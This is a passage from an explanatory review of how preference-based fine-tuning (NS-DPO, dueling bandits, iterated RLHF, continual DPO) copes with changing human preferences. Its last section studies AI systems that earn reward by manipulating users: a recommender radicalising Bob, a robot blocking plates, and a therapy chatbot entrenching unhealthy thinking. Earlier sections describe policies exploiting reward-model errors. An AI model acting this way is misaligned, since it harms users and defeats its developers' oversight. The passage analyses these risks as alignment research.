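Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of test pairs in the right order with any discount factor between 0.5 and 0.97, which is encouraging for developers who cannot work out the best value exactly. Above 0.97, its results became more like those of ordinary DPO. The variation budget in this simulation is about 3.1, so the recommended formula gives a discount factor of 0.94, near the upper end of the successful range.

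The researchers also tested a sliding window. A window of 33 steps, almost exactly the period since preferences had settled, eventually did as well as NS-DPO. A 10-step window reached similar accuracy but took longer to train, and much longer windows did worse because they included the old preferences. NS-DPO trained faster and was less sensitive to its setting. This supports discounting when preferences change once and then stay the same. A developer would usually not know how far back the window should reach.

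The next experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model from Meta. In the first, the researchers used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers from different countries, to simulate a population whose opinions moved from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Again, opinions shifted gradually during the middle third of the period and were otherwise stable. NS-DPO's accuracy on new questions was above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. The researchers had kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries, so NS-DPO's advantage might be smaller when opinions differ less.

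They also tried adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO. The model could in principle learn to answer the same question differently at different dates. Adding the time step had no meaningful effect, possibly because the date alone carries no information about what people want. The model has to work out from scattered examples how preferences on each topic vary with a number in the prompt, then apply the pattern to a time step it has never seen.

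The UltraFeedback experiment, described earlier, switched between two reward models that disagreed on some of the pairs. NS-DPO used a discount factor of 0.95. The table shows how this discounting changes the balance of the training data.

| Step at which preferences switched | Share of labels from after the switch | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
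| 81 | 20% | 65% |

When preferences switch at step 81, fewer than half of the labels reflect the new preferences, but those labels receive more than half of the total weight. This explains how NS-DPO could stay above 50% accuracy even when the preference had changed for every pair, though accuracy just above 50% would still be poor for a system meant to follow current preferences.

When preferences did not switch, NS-DPO did about as well as DPO. Son and colleagues take this as a reason to use NS-DPO even when nobody knows whether preferences have changed. But a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the 100 steps of data to the equivalent of about 39. Accuracy measured on the 500 test comparisons has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a small loss from discounting could easily go unnoticed. The loss would probably be larger for a developer with fewer labels or a stronger discount.

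The last dataset, Helpful-Harmless, contains responses to prompts that often ask for something harmful. The researchers labelled earlier pairs by helpfulness and later pairs by safety. When the switch was sudden, NS-DPO's advantage grew as the switch moved closer to the present, as it had on UltraFeedback. In another version, the labels were based on helpfulness for the first third of the period, shifted gradually towards safety in the second, and were based on safety in the last. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points in this version.

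For the sudden changes on this dataset, the researchers set the discount factor using the date of the switch, t_cp:

$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\log 100}{100-t_{cp}}$$

If the switch comes at step 81, this gives γ ≈ 0.76, and every label from before the switch has less than 1% of the weight of the newest. The experiment therefore shows how well discounting can do when the developer knows when preferences changed. It is weaker evidence of how well discounting does when the developer has to work this out from the labels, though the other experiments used a fixed discount factor.

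All the drift in these experiments was simulated. The researchers assigned comparisons to time steps and changed the preferences behind the labels, without also having to deal with new prompts, new versions of the chatbot, tired raters or revised guidelines. The tests always used the newest preferences as the right answers, which should favour methods that give recent labels more weight. A later section discusses whether the newest preferences are the right target. Son and colleagues note that a developer could instead aim at an earlier date by discounting labels according to their distance from it in either direction.

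### Choosing which answers to compare

A fixed dataset may lack the comparisons that would reveal a recent change, but a system that chooses which comparisons to request can look for them. Researchers study this problem as a dueling bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options from a set of K and sees only which one wins. In the non-stationary version, the probability that one option beats another can change over time.

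Let a_t and b_t be the two options that the learner picks at time t, and let a*_t be the best option at that time. A common measure of performance is dynamic regret:

$$DR_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_t(a^*_t \succ a_t) + P_t(a^*_t \succ b_t) - 1\big]$$

Suppose the direct painkiller answer now beats the cautious one 70% of the time. The learner's regret is 0.2 if it picks the cautious answer twice, 0.1 if it picks one of each, and zero if it picks the direct answer twice. But comparing an answer with itself gives the learner no information about preferences, so if it always picked the direct answer twice, it couldn't detect another change. To track changing preferences, it has to incur some regret by occasionally testing an answer that seems worse.

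Static regret compares a learner with the best single fixed option. If 80% of people prefer the cautious answer in the first half of the period and 30% do in the second, the cautious answer is better on average. A learner that always chose it would have no static regret, even though most people preferred the other answer in the second half. Dynamic regret counts this failure because its benchmark changes when preferences do.

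Saha and Gupta (2022), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, study both measures. For dynamic regret, Saha and Gupta prove two guarantees, one for preferences that switch and one for preferences that vary continuously:

$$\tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{SKT}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde{O}\big(V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}\big)$$

S is the number of effective switches in preferences, and V_T measures the total amount of continuous change, much like the variation budget in NS-DPO. They also prove matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can have a substantially better guarantee in these settings. With ten options and ten switches, the first guarantee limits average regret per choice to about 0.10 after 10,000 choices and 0.01 after a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

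These guarantees can approach zero regret per choice because they average regret over the whole period. A switch at the last step adds at most 0.5 to the total regret, which hardly affects an average over a million steps. NS-DPO's task is harder in this respect because its regret depends only on preferences at the end.

Counting every switch can also exaggerate the difficulty, since some changes don't affect which option the learner should choose. Suk and Agarwal, in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, describe earlier work by Buening and Saha that counts only changes in the winner that pose a real challenge. Buening and Saha define the winner as the option that beats every other option head to head, and their best guarantees require preferences to be orderly enough to rule out cycles. Suk and Agarwal prove a similar result for the Borda winner, the option with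 the best average chance of beating the others. Their algorithm avoids one of the main obstacles to using NS-DPO's recommended formula, because it does not need to know in advance how much preferences will change.

A chatbot developer can borrow the idea of testing answers that seem worse, but the guarantees don't carry over directly. Bandit algorithms choose among a fixed set of options and can adjust after every answer. A chatbot can write an enormous number of responses to each prompt, and its developer may wait weeks for new labels. Detecting a fall from 70% to 40% also takes about 40 new comparisons, as calculated earlier, so if one conversation in 20 includes a suitable comparison, the developer needs about 800 conversations on that topic. Some users in those conversations will see an answer that most people like less, so for medical or other high-risk questions the developer may prefer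 paid raters.

### Methods without a discount factor

A developer can also prepare for changed preferences without using dates. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) aim to keep a model performing well when its users' preferences differ from those in its training data, including when cultural change causes the difference. They use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do as well as possible under the least favourable data distribution within some distance of the training distribution.

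In a simplified calculation for the painkiller pair, 70% of the pooled labels favour the cautious answer. If the developer allows for the true share being up to 10 points higher or lower, the model learns the least favourable value, 60%. If the range is wide enough to include the current 30%, the model learns 50%. This makes the model less confident in an outdated preference, but it never learns the new one, because the method has no information about which direction preferences have moved.

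In-context reward adaptation gives the reward model a few recent comparisons as part of its input, along with the response it has to score. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the score can change when the comparisons change. To learn to use the comparisons, the model has to train on many situations with different preferences, each with its own set of comparisons. Older rounds of feedback remain useful as examples of what people may want, and the recent comparisons indicate which of these preferences applies now.

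A simple version of this inference uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the model has learned two possible standards for medical answers. Under the old standard, raters prefer the cautious answer to the direct one 80% of the time, and under the new standard they prefer it 30% of the time. The old standard starts out four times as likely as the new one. Each recent rater who chooses the direct answer multiplies the odds of the new standard by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each who chooses the cautious answer multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If seven of ten recent raters choose the direct answer, the new standard has a probability of about 99%.

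This is much faster than reweighting, which in the same example needed another full round to reverse the ranking at a discount factor of 0.5. It is faster because it assumes that there are only two possible standards and that both are known. If people want something the model has never encountered, such as a direct answer with a link to a pharmacist, the examples may not identify it. With ten independent labels, the new standard would come out ahead about 0.6% of the time when nothing had changed, and the old one would stay ahead about 15% of the time after a real change. These errors would be more common if tired raters or a new interface affected all ten labels at once.

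*Learning What Matters Now* applies this kind of inference to an agent that makes a series of decisions while balancing several objectives. The agent keeps a probability distribution over how much each objective matters, updates it from recent interaction and adjusts its behaviour to match. For a chatbot, the objectives might be caution and directness, whose relative importance could differ between a question about painkillers and one about cooking. The method avoids retraining every time priorities change, but the developer has to decide how long an inferred change should last, because a user who wants a quick answer without warnings today may want the warnings back tomorrow.

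## Retraining over successive rounds

Each round of retraining changes the chatbot, which then writes the responses that raters judge next. Old comparisons can therefore go out of date even if people's preferences haven't changed. The best-tested advice on retraining is to pool all the comparisons, but it comes from experiments in which only the chatbot changed.

### One full cycle

In Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, one round of the cycle has four steps:

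1. The developer samples two responses to each prompt from the latest policy.
2. Raters choose the better response in each pair.
3. The developer trains a new reward model, on the new comparisons alone or on old and new together.
4. The developer trains a new policy to score well on that reward model. It can start from the latest policy or go back to the supervised model, the one that has learned only from written examples.

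Wolf and colleagues trace this practice, known as iterated RLHF, to Bai and others at Anthropic in 2022. Bai's team found that reward models were unreliable among high-scoring responses, where they had little data, so the team collected comparisons of responses from newer policies. Ziegler and others (2019) had already seen policies exploit errors in the reward model when fine-tuning language models from human preferences.

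The first step limits which changes in preference a developer can notice. If the policy gives the cautious painkiller answer 84% of the time, 27% of the sampled pairs are mixed, with one cautious and one direct answer. If it favours the cautious answer by 4,800 to 1, as in the earlier calculation with β at 0.1, only about one pair in 2,400 is mixed. Raters who now want the direct answer would almost never get to choose it. The developer would have to sample nearly 100,000 pairs to find the 40 or so mixed ones needed to detect a drop from 70% to 40%. The developer can avoid this by sampling some responses from an older model or writing some by hand.

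### Why an old reward model fails on new responses

Suppose people judge medical answers only by the number of warnings, w, and the true score is

$$r(w) = w - \frac{w^2}{8}$$

The best answer has four warnings. In the first round, the chatbot's answers contain either no warnings or two, and 82% of raters prefer two. A simple reward model that adds 0.75 points for every warning fits these comparisons perfectly. The chatbot learns to add warnings and is soon writing eight or ten. The reward model predicts that 82% of raters will prefer ten warnings to eight, but only 8% do.

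If the developer trains the same simple model on the new comparisons alone, it learns that each warning lowers an answer's score by 1.25 points and that the best answer has none. The two reward models lead to opposite conclusions about warnings, although nobody's preferences have changed. A more flexible model with a squared term, trained on both rounds, recovers the true curve and its peak at four warnings, which is the main argument for keeping old comparisons.

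Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but they too are unreliable on unfamiliar responses, and training pushes the policy towards the ones they overrate. The policy's score then keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a fitted reward model depends on the responses in its training data even when the data are unlimited. Let π be the policy that wrote the responses, P(y ≻ y′) the true chance that a rater prefers y to y′, and r^π the best-fitting scores. Setting the slope of the reward-model loss to zero gives, for every response y,

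$$\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,\sigma\big(r^{\pi}(y)-r^{\pi}(y')\big) = \sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

The right-hand side is the probability that y beats a random response from the policy, and the scores must reproduce this probability. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly for every pair, the true scores reproduce it for any policy. Otherwise, a response's score depends on which responses it is compared with.

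Suppose 55% of people prefer the cautious painkiller answer to the direct one. A third answer, a list of links, ties with the cautious answer but loses to the direct one 80% of the time. If 5% of the policy's responses are lists of links and the other two kinds are equally common, the cautious answer wins 52% of its comparisons and the direct one wins 49%. If a later policy writes lists of links half the time, the direct answer wins 64% and the cautious one 51%. The new reward model then ranks the direct answer above the cautious one. The earlier example from Shirali and colleagues has a similar reversal, but here the policy's training could have caused it.

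Munos and colleagues propose a preference model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one people will prefer. With enough data, it learns P(y ≻ y′), which does not depend on how often the policy writes each response. A developer could then keep the model and add to it each round, but must retrain a reward model from scratch. With limited data, the preference model can still be wrong about unfamiliar responses. Its inputs also don't include the date, so it would average over a change in preferences, as a reward model does.

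### Four rounds with a judge that never changes

Wolf and colleagues ran the cycle four times with a simulated rater, a reward model with 7 billion parameters that stayed the same throughout. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the rater's verdicts had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public test set. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very small penalty (β was 0.0001), and the rater scored its answers to 2,000 other instructions. They ran most set-ups with eight random seeds.

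One round was not enough, because the judge's scores collapsed and became negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats of Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting point. The researchers then compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Outcome by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest round; all rounds; a sample from all rounds, equal in size to one round | All rounds did best; the sample was slightly ahead of the newest round |
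| Reward model | Newest; average score of all models; lowest score from any model; average of the models' parameters | With 70 million parameters, averaging scores or parameters gave little benefit; with 160 million, average and lowest scores came close to pooling all comparisons |
| Starting policy | Supervised model; latest policy; a point between the latest policy and its own starting point | The supervised model was the most reliable |

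Pooling all the comparisons helped most when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats from its starting point. Much of the advantage probably came from quantity, since by the fourth round the pooled data contained four times as many comparisons as either alternative. The sample from all four rounds, which was no larger than the newest round, did only slightly better than the newest round alone. A developer who could buy four times as many new comparisons might do as well without the old ones, but Wolf and colleagues did not test this.

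Starting from the latest policy gave the worst results. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Prolonged training had made their answers less varied, so further training had a narrower range to select from. Starting from an intermediate point improved results steadily on average but could not correct the worst runs. This approach worked better with the larger reward models.

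Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whichever options the researchers chose. Average scores showed only part of it. The full distribution of scores from the small reward models diverged again from the judge's as the policy moved far from its starting point.

The cycle is also not guaranteed to settle down. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the responses it leads to would produce the same model. Earlier researchers proved that repeated retraining reaches such a model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. RLHF generally violates this condition. With β at 0.0001, a change of 0.001 in the score difference between two responses multiplies the best policy's odds of choosing one over the other by about 22,000, though training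 stops well before it reaches that policy.

### When the judge changes too

The simulated judge in these experiments never changed, so its old verdicts still matched its preferences, and adding old comparisons could only reduce errors. When human raters' preferences have changed, pooling old and new comparisons also brings in outdated verdicts. The experiments therefore support pooling when responses change, but they provide no evidence about what to do when preferences change.

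Old comparisons can still be useful after preferences change. Suppose the number of warnings people prefer falls from four to one, so that the true score becomes w/4 − w²/8. The first-round comparisons, in which 82% preferred two warnings to none, are now misleading, because people are evenly split between the two. But 98% would still prefer eight warnings to ten, so the second-round comparisons still rank the answers correctly. A developer who deletes both rounds loses the evidence against answers that almost nobody has ever wanted, and the next reward model may overrate them again.

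Combining old and new reward models has the same weakness as combining old and new labels. In the five-round painkiller example, a separate reward model for each round would give the cautious answer a lead of 1.39 in the first four rounds and −0.85 in the fifth. The average lead is 0.94, slightly more than the 0.85 from pooled labels. Judging each answer by the lowest score any model gives it is worse. If each model's scores for the two answers average zero, the cautious answer's lowest score is −0.42 and the direct answer's is −0.69, so the cautious answer wins. It would keep winning however many later rounds agreed with the fifth, because a single old reward model is enough to keep the direct answer's lowest score at −0.69.

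The starting policy can also preserve old preferences. Suppose the developer trains each reward model only on the newest round, but each policy starts from the previous one and pays a penalty for moving away from it. If training reaches the best policy each time, the score differences add up:

$$\log\frac{\pi_k(A)}{\pi_k(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{k} d_t$$

Here π₀ is the supervised model and d_t is A's lead over B in round t. With β at 0.5 and a supervised model that gives each answer half the time, the fifth policy gives the cautious answer about 12,000 times as often as the direct one, even though its reward model correctly scores the direct one higher. A policy trained from the supervised model with the same reward model gives the cautious answer only 16% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the best policy, so the difference would be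 smaller. But a developer who has removed the old labels can still get the old behaviour by starting from the previous round's policy.

### Training on one preference after another

Developers often continue training the latest policy because retraining from the beginning is expensive. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects preferences learned earlier. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on a second, using the model from the end of the first stage as the reference model for the second. They used four public datasets and tried both orders for each pair of objectives.

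Both measures of the outcome are relative to the original model. The margin is the average amount by which training has raised the preferred response over the other one. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which training has moved the model towards the preferred response, so 50% means no net progress. The table shows how the second stage affected the first objective.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin on the first objective | Accuracy on the first objective |
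|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 to 0.707 | 67.0% to 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 to 0.228 | 66.1% to 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 to 3.776 | 86.1% to 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 to 0.720 | 66.0% to 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 to 16.930 | 95.6% to 95.9% |
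| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 to 1.230 | 67.3% to 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 to 15.114 | 85.1% to 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 to 13.114 | 82.4% to 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness after harmlessness removed about a quarter of the harmlessness margin, and training in the reverse order removed more than two thirds of the helpfulness margin. The model still did better on the first objective than before any training, so the forgetting was partial. On UltraFeedback there was no forgetting. Training on instruction following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%, so the two objectives seem to reward much the same answers.

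A developer who checks only the average margin could miss losses on individual pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin nearly doubled because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on others, but accuracy fell by almost 10 points. With the same training order on HH-RLHF, 39% of helpfulness pairs improved during the second stage, and the largest losses were on the pairs where the model had been most confident.

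The researchers also tested whether the second objective directly opposed the first. They compared the directions in which the two objectives would change the model's trainable parameters and found them almost unrelated, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028 (−1 would mean opposite directions). They suggest that forgetting comes from more indirect drift, but call the evidence only suggestive. Direct conflict remains possible because random variation between batches pulls the measured cosines towards zero, and a slight opposition can add up over the roughly 280 training steps of a stage on HH-RLHF.

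The forgetting in these results is limited evidence of what happens when raters change their minds. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness data share less than 1% of their prompts, and the researchers found no pair with opposite labels in the two sets. The model lost part of what it had learned from one set while training on different prompts in the other. If raters reverse their verdict on the same pair of answers, the second stage has to undo the first, and the sum of score differences above suggests that one round of training on the reversed labels may not be enough.

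### Holding on to earlier policies

Some researchers try to prevent forgetting by tying each new policy to the earlier ones. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, turn each ranking of responses into a target for the policy. With J responses ranked from worst (j = 1) to best (j = J), the response in place j gets a reward of (2j − J − 1)/J. In a pair, the worse response gets −0.5 and the better one 0.5. The method then combines these rewards with the previous policy:

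$$P^*_t(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{\mathrm{Adv}(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\mathrm{Adv}(y')/\beta}}$$

Adv(y) is the reward, and the sum covers only the ranked responses. If the previous policy was equally likely to give either response and β is 1, the target is 73% for the better response and 27% for the other. Training moves the new policy towards these targets. The developer also stores 1% of the old examples with their original targets, and training penalises the new policy for departing from those targets. The stored targets are fixed, whereas repeated DPO training on stored pairs can keep widening the gap between the two responses.

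A second paper on the method, *COPR* (2024), adjusts the penalty automatically. The penalty grows while the policy is further from an earlier task's targets than it was when the current task began, and shrinks when the policy is closer. The researchers trained Llama-7B on answering questions, then summarising Reddit posts, then writing positive film reviews, storing 5% of the old data. The final average score was 0.774, compared with 0.758 for DPO with the same amount of stored data and 0.700 for the new method without the penalty on old tasks. Retraining on all the data scored slightly higher than the new method on all three tasks, though its results varied much more.

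The method's effect on forgetting is less clear. In the second paper, its average drop from the best earlier score was 0.029, slightly more than DPO's 0.024, although it finished ahead on every task. Zhang and colleagues reported no net drop for one version of the method with 1% of old data stored, but the second paper reports a drop of 0.041 with the same amount stored. The three tasks also differ, so neither result shows how well the method works when people reverse a preference.

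In the painkiller case, the penalty could prevent a correct update. The stored examples favour the cautious answer, so the penalty grows as training on current ratings moves the policy towards the direct answer. A developer could delete the stored examples on this topic and keep the others, but would first have to know which preferences had changed.

### When forgetting is a fault

The usual measure of forgetting is the best earlier score on an old task minus the current score. This assumes that the old labels are still correct. Suppose a policy always gives the cautious answer to questions about painkillers, which matches 80% of the old labels. Raters then change their minds, and after retraining the policy always gives the direct answer, which matches only 20% of the old labels. The measure counts this drop of 60 percentage points as forgetting, even though the policy changed as the developer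 wanted.

Forgetting an old verdict is a fault if current raters would still give it, but it is the update the developer wanted if they would now give the opposite one. To tell the two apart, the developer needs current raters to judge a sample of old comparisons again. (This treats their judgment as the standard, which later sections question.) Suppose they judge 1,000 old comparisons and reverse 200 of the verdicts, and two candidate policies each depart from the old verdict in 150 cases. Both policies have the same forgetting score. But raters reversed the verdict in 130 of the first policy's 150 cases and only 30 of the second's, so the first policy has lost 20 verdicts that still hold and the second has lost 120.

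By this test, the loss of harmlessness on HH-RLHF looks like a fault, since no rater had reversed a harmlessness label. Such losses are easy to miss because a new round may contain no prompts on the affected topic. For example, a company that retrains its chatbot on complaints about needless caution could weaken the chatbot's responses to people in danger, even though no rater asked for that.

### A round that contradicts the earlier ones

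Suppose each round in the five-round painkiller example contains 1,000 comparisons on many topics. Before retraining, the developer asks current raters to judge 400 old comparisons again under the old guidelines, in addition to the usual anchor comparisons. The invented results below show how many of the new judgments agree with the original majority.

| Old comparisons (100 of each) | Agreed then | Agree now | What to do with the old labels |
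|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious or direct answer on ordinary painkiller doses | 80% | 32% | Remove |
| Cautious or direct answer when the user may have taken an overdose | 92% | 90% | Keep |
| Four warnings or ten | 92% | 95% | Keep |
| Cautious or direct answer on herbal remedies | 75% | 64% | Keep for now and collect more |

The repeated comparisons use the old responses and guidelines, and returning raters show the same drop on painkillers, so the most likely cause is a real change in preference. If 78% had still agreed, the developer would keep the old labels and look for something unusual in the fifth round. The 11-point drop on herbal remedies could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 comparisons at each date.

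Removing the old painkiller labels leaves 100 labels from the fifth round, which give a standard error of 4.6 points. The developer buys 300 more, which halves the error, and samples responses from both the supervised model and the latest policy so that enough pairs contain one cautious and one direct answer. A less drastic option is to keep the old labels but give them less weight, as NS-DPO does, and to do this only for this topic.

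The developer trains one new reward model on the edited data and does not average it with the earlier ones. A good model should agree with about 70% of the new painkiller labels held out of training. Its agreement with the old painkiller labels should fall to about 20%, which would look alarming in a standard test. On the overdose questions, it should still favour cautious answers as strongly as before.

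Training starts from the supervised model, because the latest policy has been trained on the old preference for four rounds. The supervised model may have learned the same preference from its written examples. If it gives the cautious answer 80% of the time and β is 0.5, the new policy will still give that answer 42% of the time, compared with 16% if the supervised model had given it half the time. The developer can correct this by replacing some of the examples before training begins.

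The new policy will then write answers that neither the raters nor the reward model has seen, such as a bare dose with no mention of the wine. The developer samples these answers for the sixth round and has raters compare them with fuller ones. It also retests the policy on the overdose questions before release. If the new policy does worse on them than the old one, the developer adds more of the old overdose comparisons and retrains.

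## Which preferences to optimise when the system can change them

The retraining procedure in the last section uses current raters' preferences as its standard. That standard is questionable if the chatbot helped change those preferences, because training on the raters' feedback could then reward the chatbot for making people easier to please.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier preferences or her later ones. Suppose its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well.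 She would end up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She would endorse this outcome by then, but it might have horrified her when she gave the original instructions.

### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe sequential decisions with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

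$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The set 𝒮 contains the states of the outside world, and 𝒜 contains the system's actions. Each θ in Θ is a cognitive state of the person, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule 𝒯 gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, and this probability depends on the system's action a_t. The dynamic Bradley-Terry model also lets scores change over time, but the system's actions don't affect how they change.

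A reward function can evaluate any step, including one where the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, someone can dislike the idea of enjoying propaganda next year, even though she would enjoy it at the time.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over a horizon of H steps. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ (every cognitive state that some policy could bring about). The developer then needs a further rule for deciding which cognitive states' evaluations count. Carroll and colleagues write this rule as a utility function U(ξ), which assigns a number to a whole history ξ of states, cognitive states and actions.

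Carroll and colleagues argue that treating the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world, and using one reward function that depends on it, doesn't remove the need to decide how to choose which preferences to optimise. They say this approach either leaves that decision open or makes it implicitly, by evaluating each step as the person does at that moment.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

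The main example has two cognitive states and two actions. At each step, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed him the content and his natural self if it did nothing.

| Bob's cognitive state | Reward for showing the content | Reward for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

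(The rewards for doing nothing come from a second example, which the paper describes as mathematically identical. Using 0 instead of 10 would change only the two-step result below, to a tie.)

Suppose the developer adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them. This is the real-time reward objective:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1})$$

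Bob starts in his natural state. With a horizon of one step, showing him the content earns −100 and doing nothing earns 10, so the system leaves him alone. With three steps, the first piece of content still earns −100, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who gives the second and third pieces 100 each. Showing him the content now earns 100 in total, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so the system shows it.

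| Horizon | Never show the content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob lowers the reward by 110 at the first step (−100 instead of 10) and raises it by 90 at every later step (100 instead of 10). Over H steps, influencing him gives a higher total when 90(H − 1) is more than 110, which is true from three steps on. Natural Bob would rate the ten-step influence plan at −1,000 and doing nothing at 100, while influenced Bob would rate them at 1,000 and −1,000. Their ratings clearly favour opposite policies, so the example is normatively ambiguous. The real-time objective resolves the ambiguity by letting the system determine which Bob rates most of the steps.

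Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for deterministic cases with two reward functions, where the person cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the average reward per step after influence can exceed the best average without it, every optimal policy influences the person when the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost while changing the person's reward function is lost only once, so its share of the total shrinks as the horizon grows.

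The real-time objective can favour influencing a person even when she would prefer inaction in every cognitive state. In another of the paper's examples, inaction earns 5 and influence earns 0 in the first state, and inaction earns 25 and influence 20 in the second. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system moves her to the second state because she rates both actions higher there.

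A variant of the cooking game Overcooked shows how a system could change someone's preferences without persuasion. A robot and a person make soup together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Each soup needs three onion deliveries but only one plate delivery, so someone who likes delivering onions can get more enjoyment from each soup. If the person starts out liking plate deliveries, a robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until she switches to delivering onions.

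### Holding people to their first preferences

An obvious remedy is the initial reward objective, which uses R_{θ_0}, what the person wanted at the start, to evaluate every step in the sum. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system never shows him conspiracy content, however long the horizon.

If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective makes the system show him the content forever. Left alone, he would lose interest after one step. But the objective uses his initial preferences, which assign 100 to every step with the content and −100 to every step without it. Even if Bob returned to his natural state and wanted the system to stop, the best policy would be to influence him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It could also happen to the plate-loving player in the cooking game, since a robot that optimises her initial preference has a reason to stop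 her from ever picking up an onion and finding that she likes it.

They describe a less artificial case, in which a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's initial preferences at a time when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Its developer then trains it to satisfy those preferences over long conversations. The chatbot may encourage the unhealthy patterns even though Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

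Collecting new feedback would not necessarily end lock-in. If the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, a new reward model trained on his current judgments will again favour conspiracy content. The feedback would look reassuringly stable to the developer.

The initial objective does not always preserve the person's first preferences either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition changes his preferences by pushing him into poetry, then keeps him there even though he now rates each step at −10.

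### Planning over shorter periods

Natural Bob was safe with a horizon of one or two steps, which suggests developers could avoid harmful influence by making systems short-sighted. This works for some kinds of influence. A system with a two-step horizon can't learn a manipulation that takes five steps, and it gains nothing from one that lowers its reward at first and raises it only much later.

Optimising only one step ahead does not prevent a system from influencing users when that influence raises the reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next click will show it. A longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A one-step system would also keep showing conspiracy content to a user who was already a conspiracy theorist.

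Some kinds of influence increase total reward only when the system optimises over an intermediate horizon. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns -10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, as its effect wears off and eventually turns negative. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would create an incentive to influence people, and lengthening it from 10 to 20 would remove that incentive. A real system has many kinds of influence available, each with its own range, so lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait might allow the system to discover how to make people addicted.

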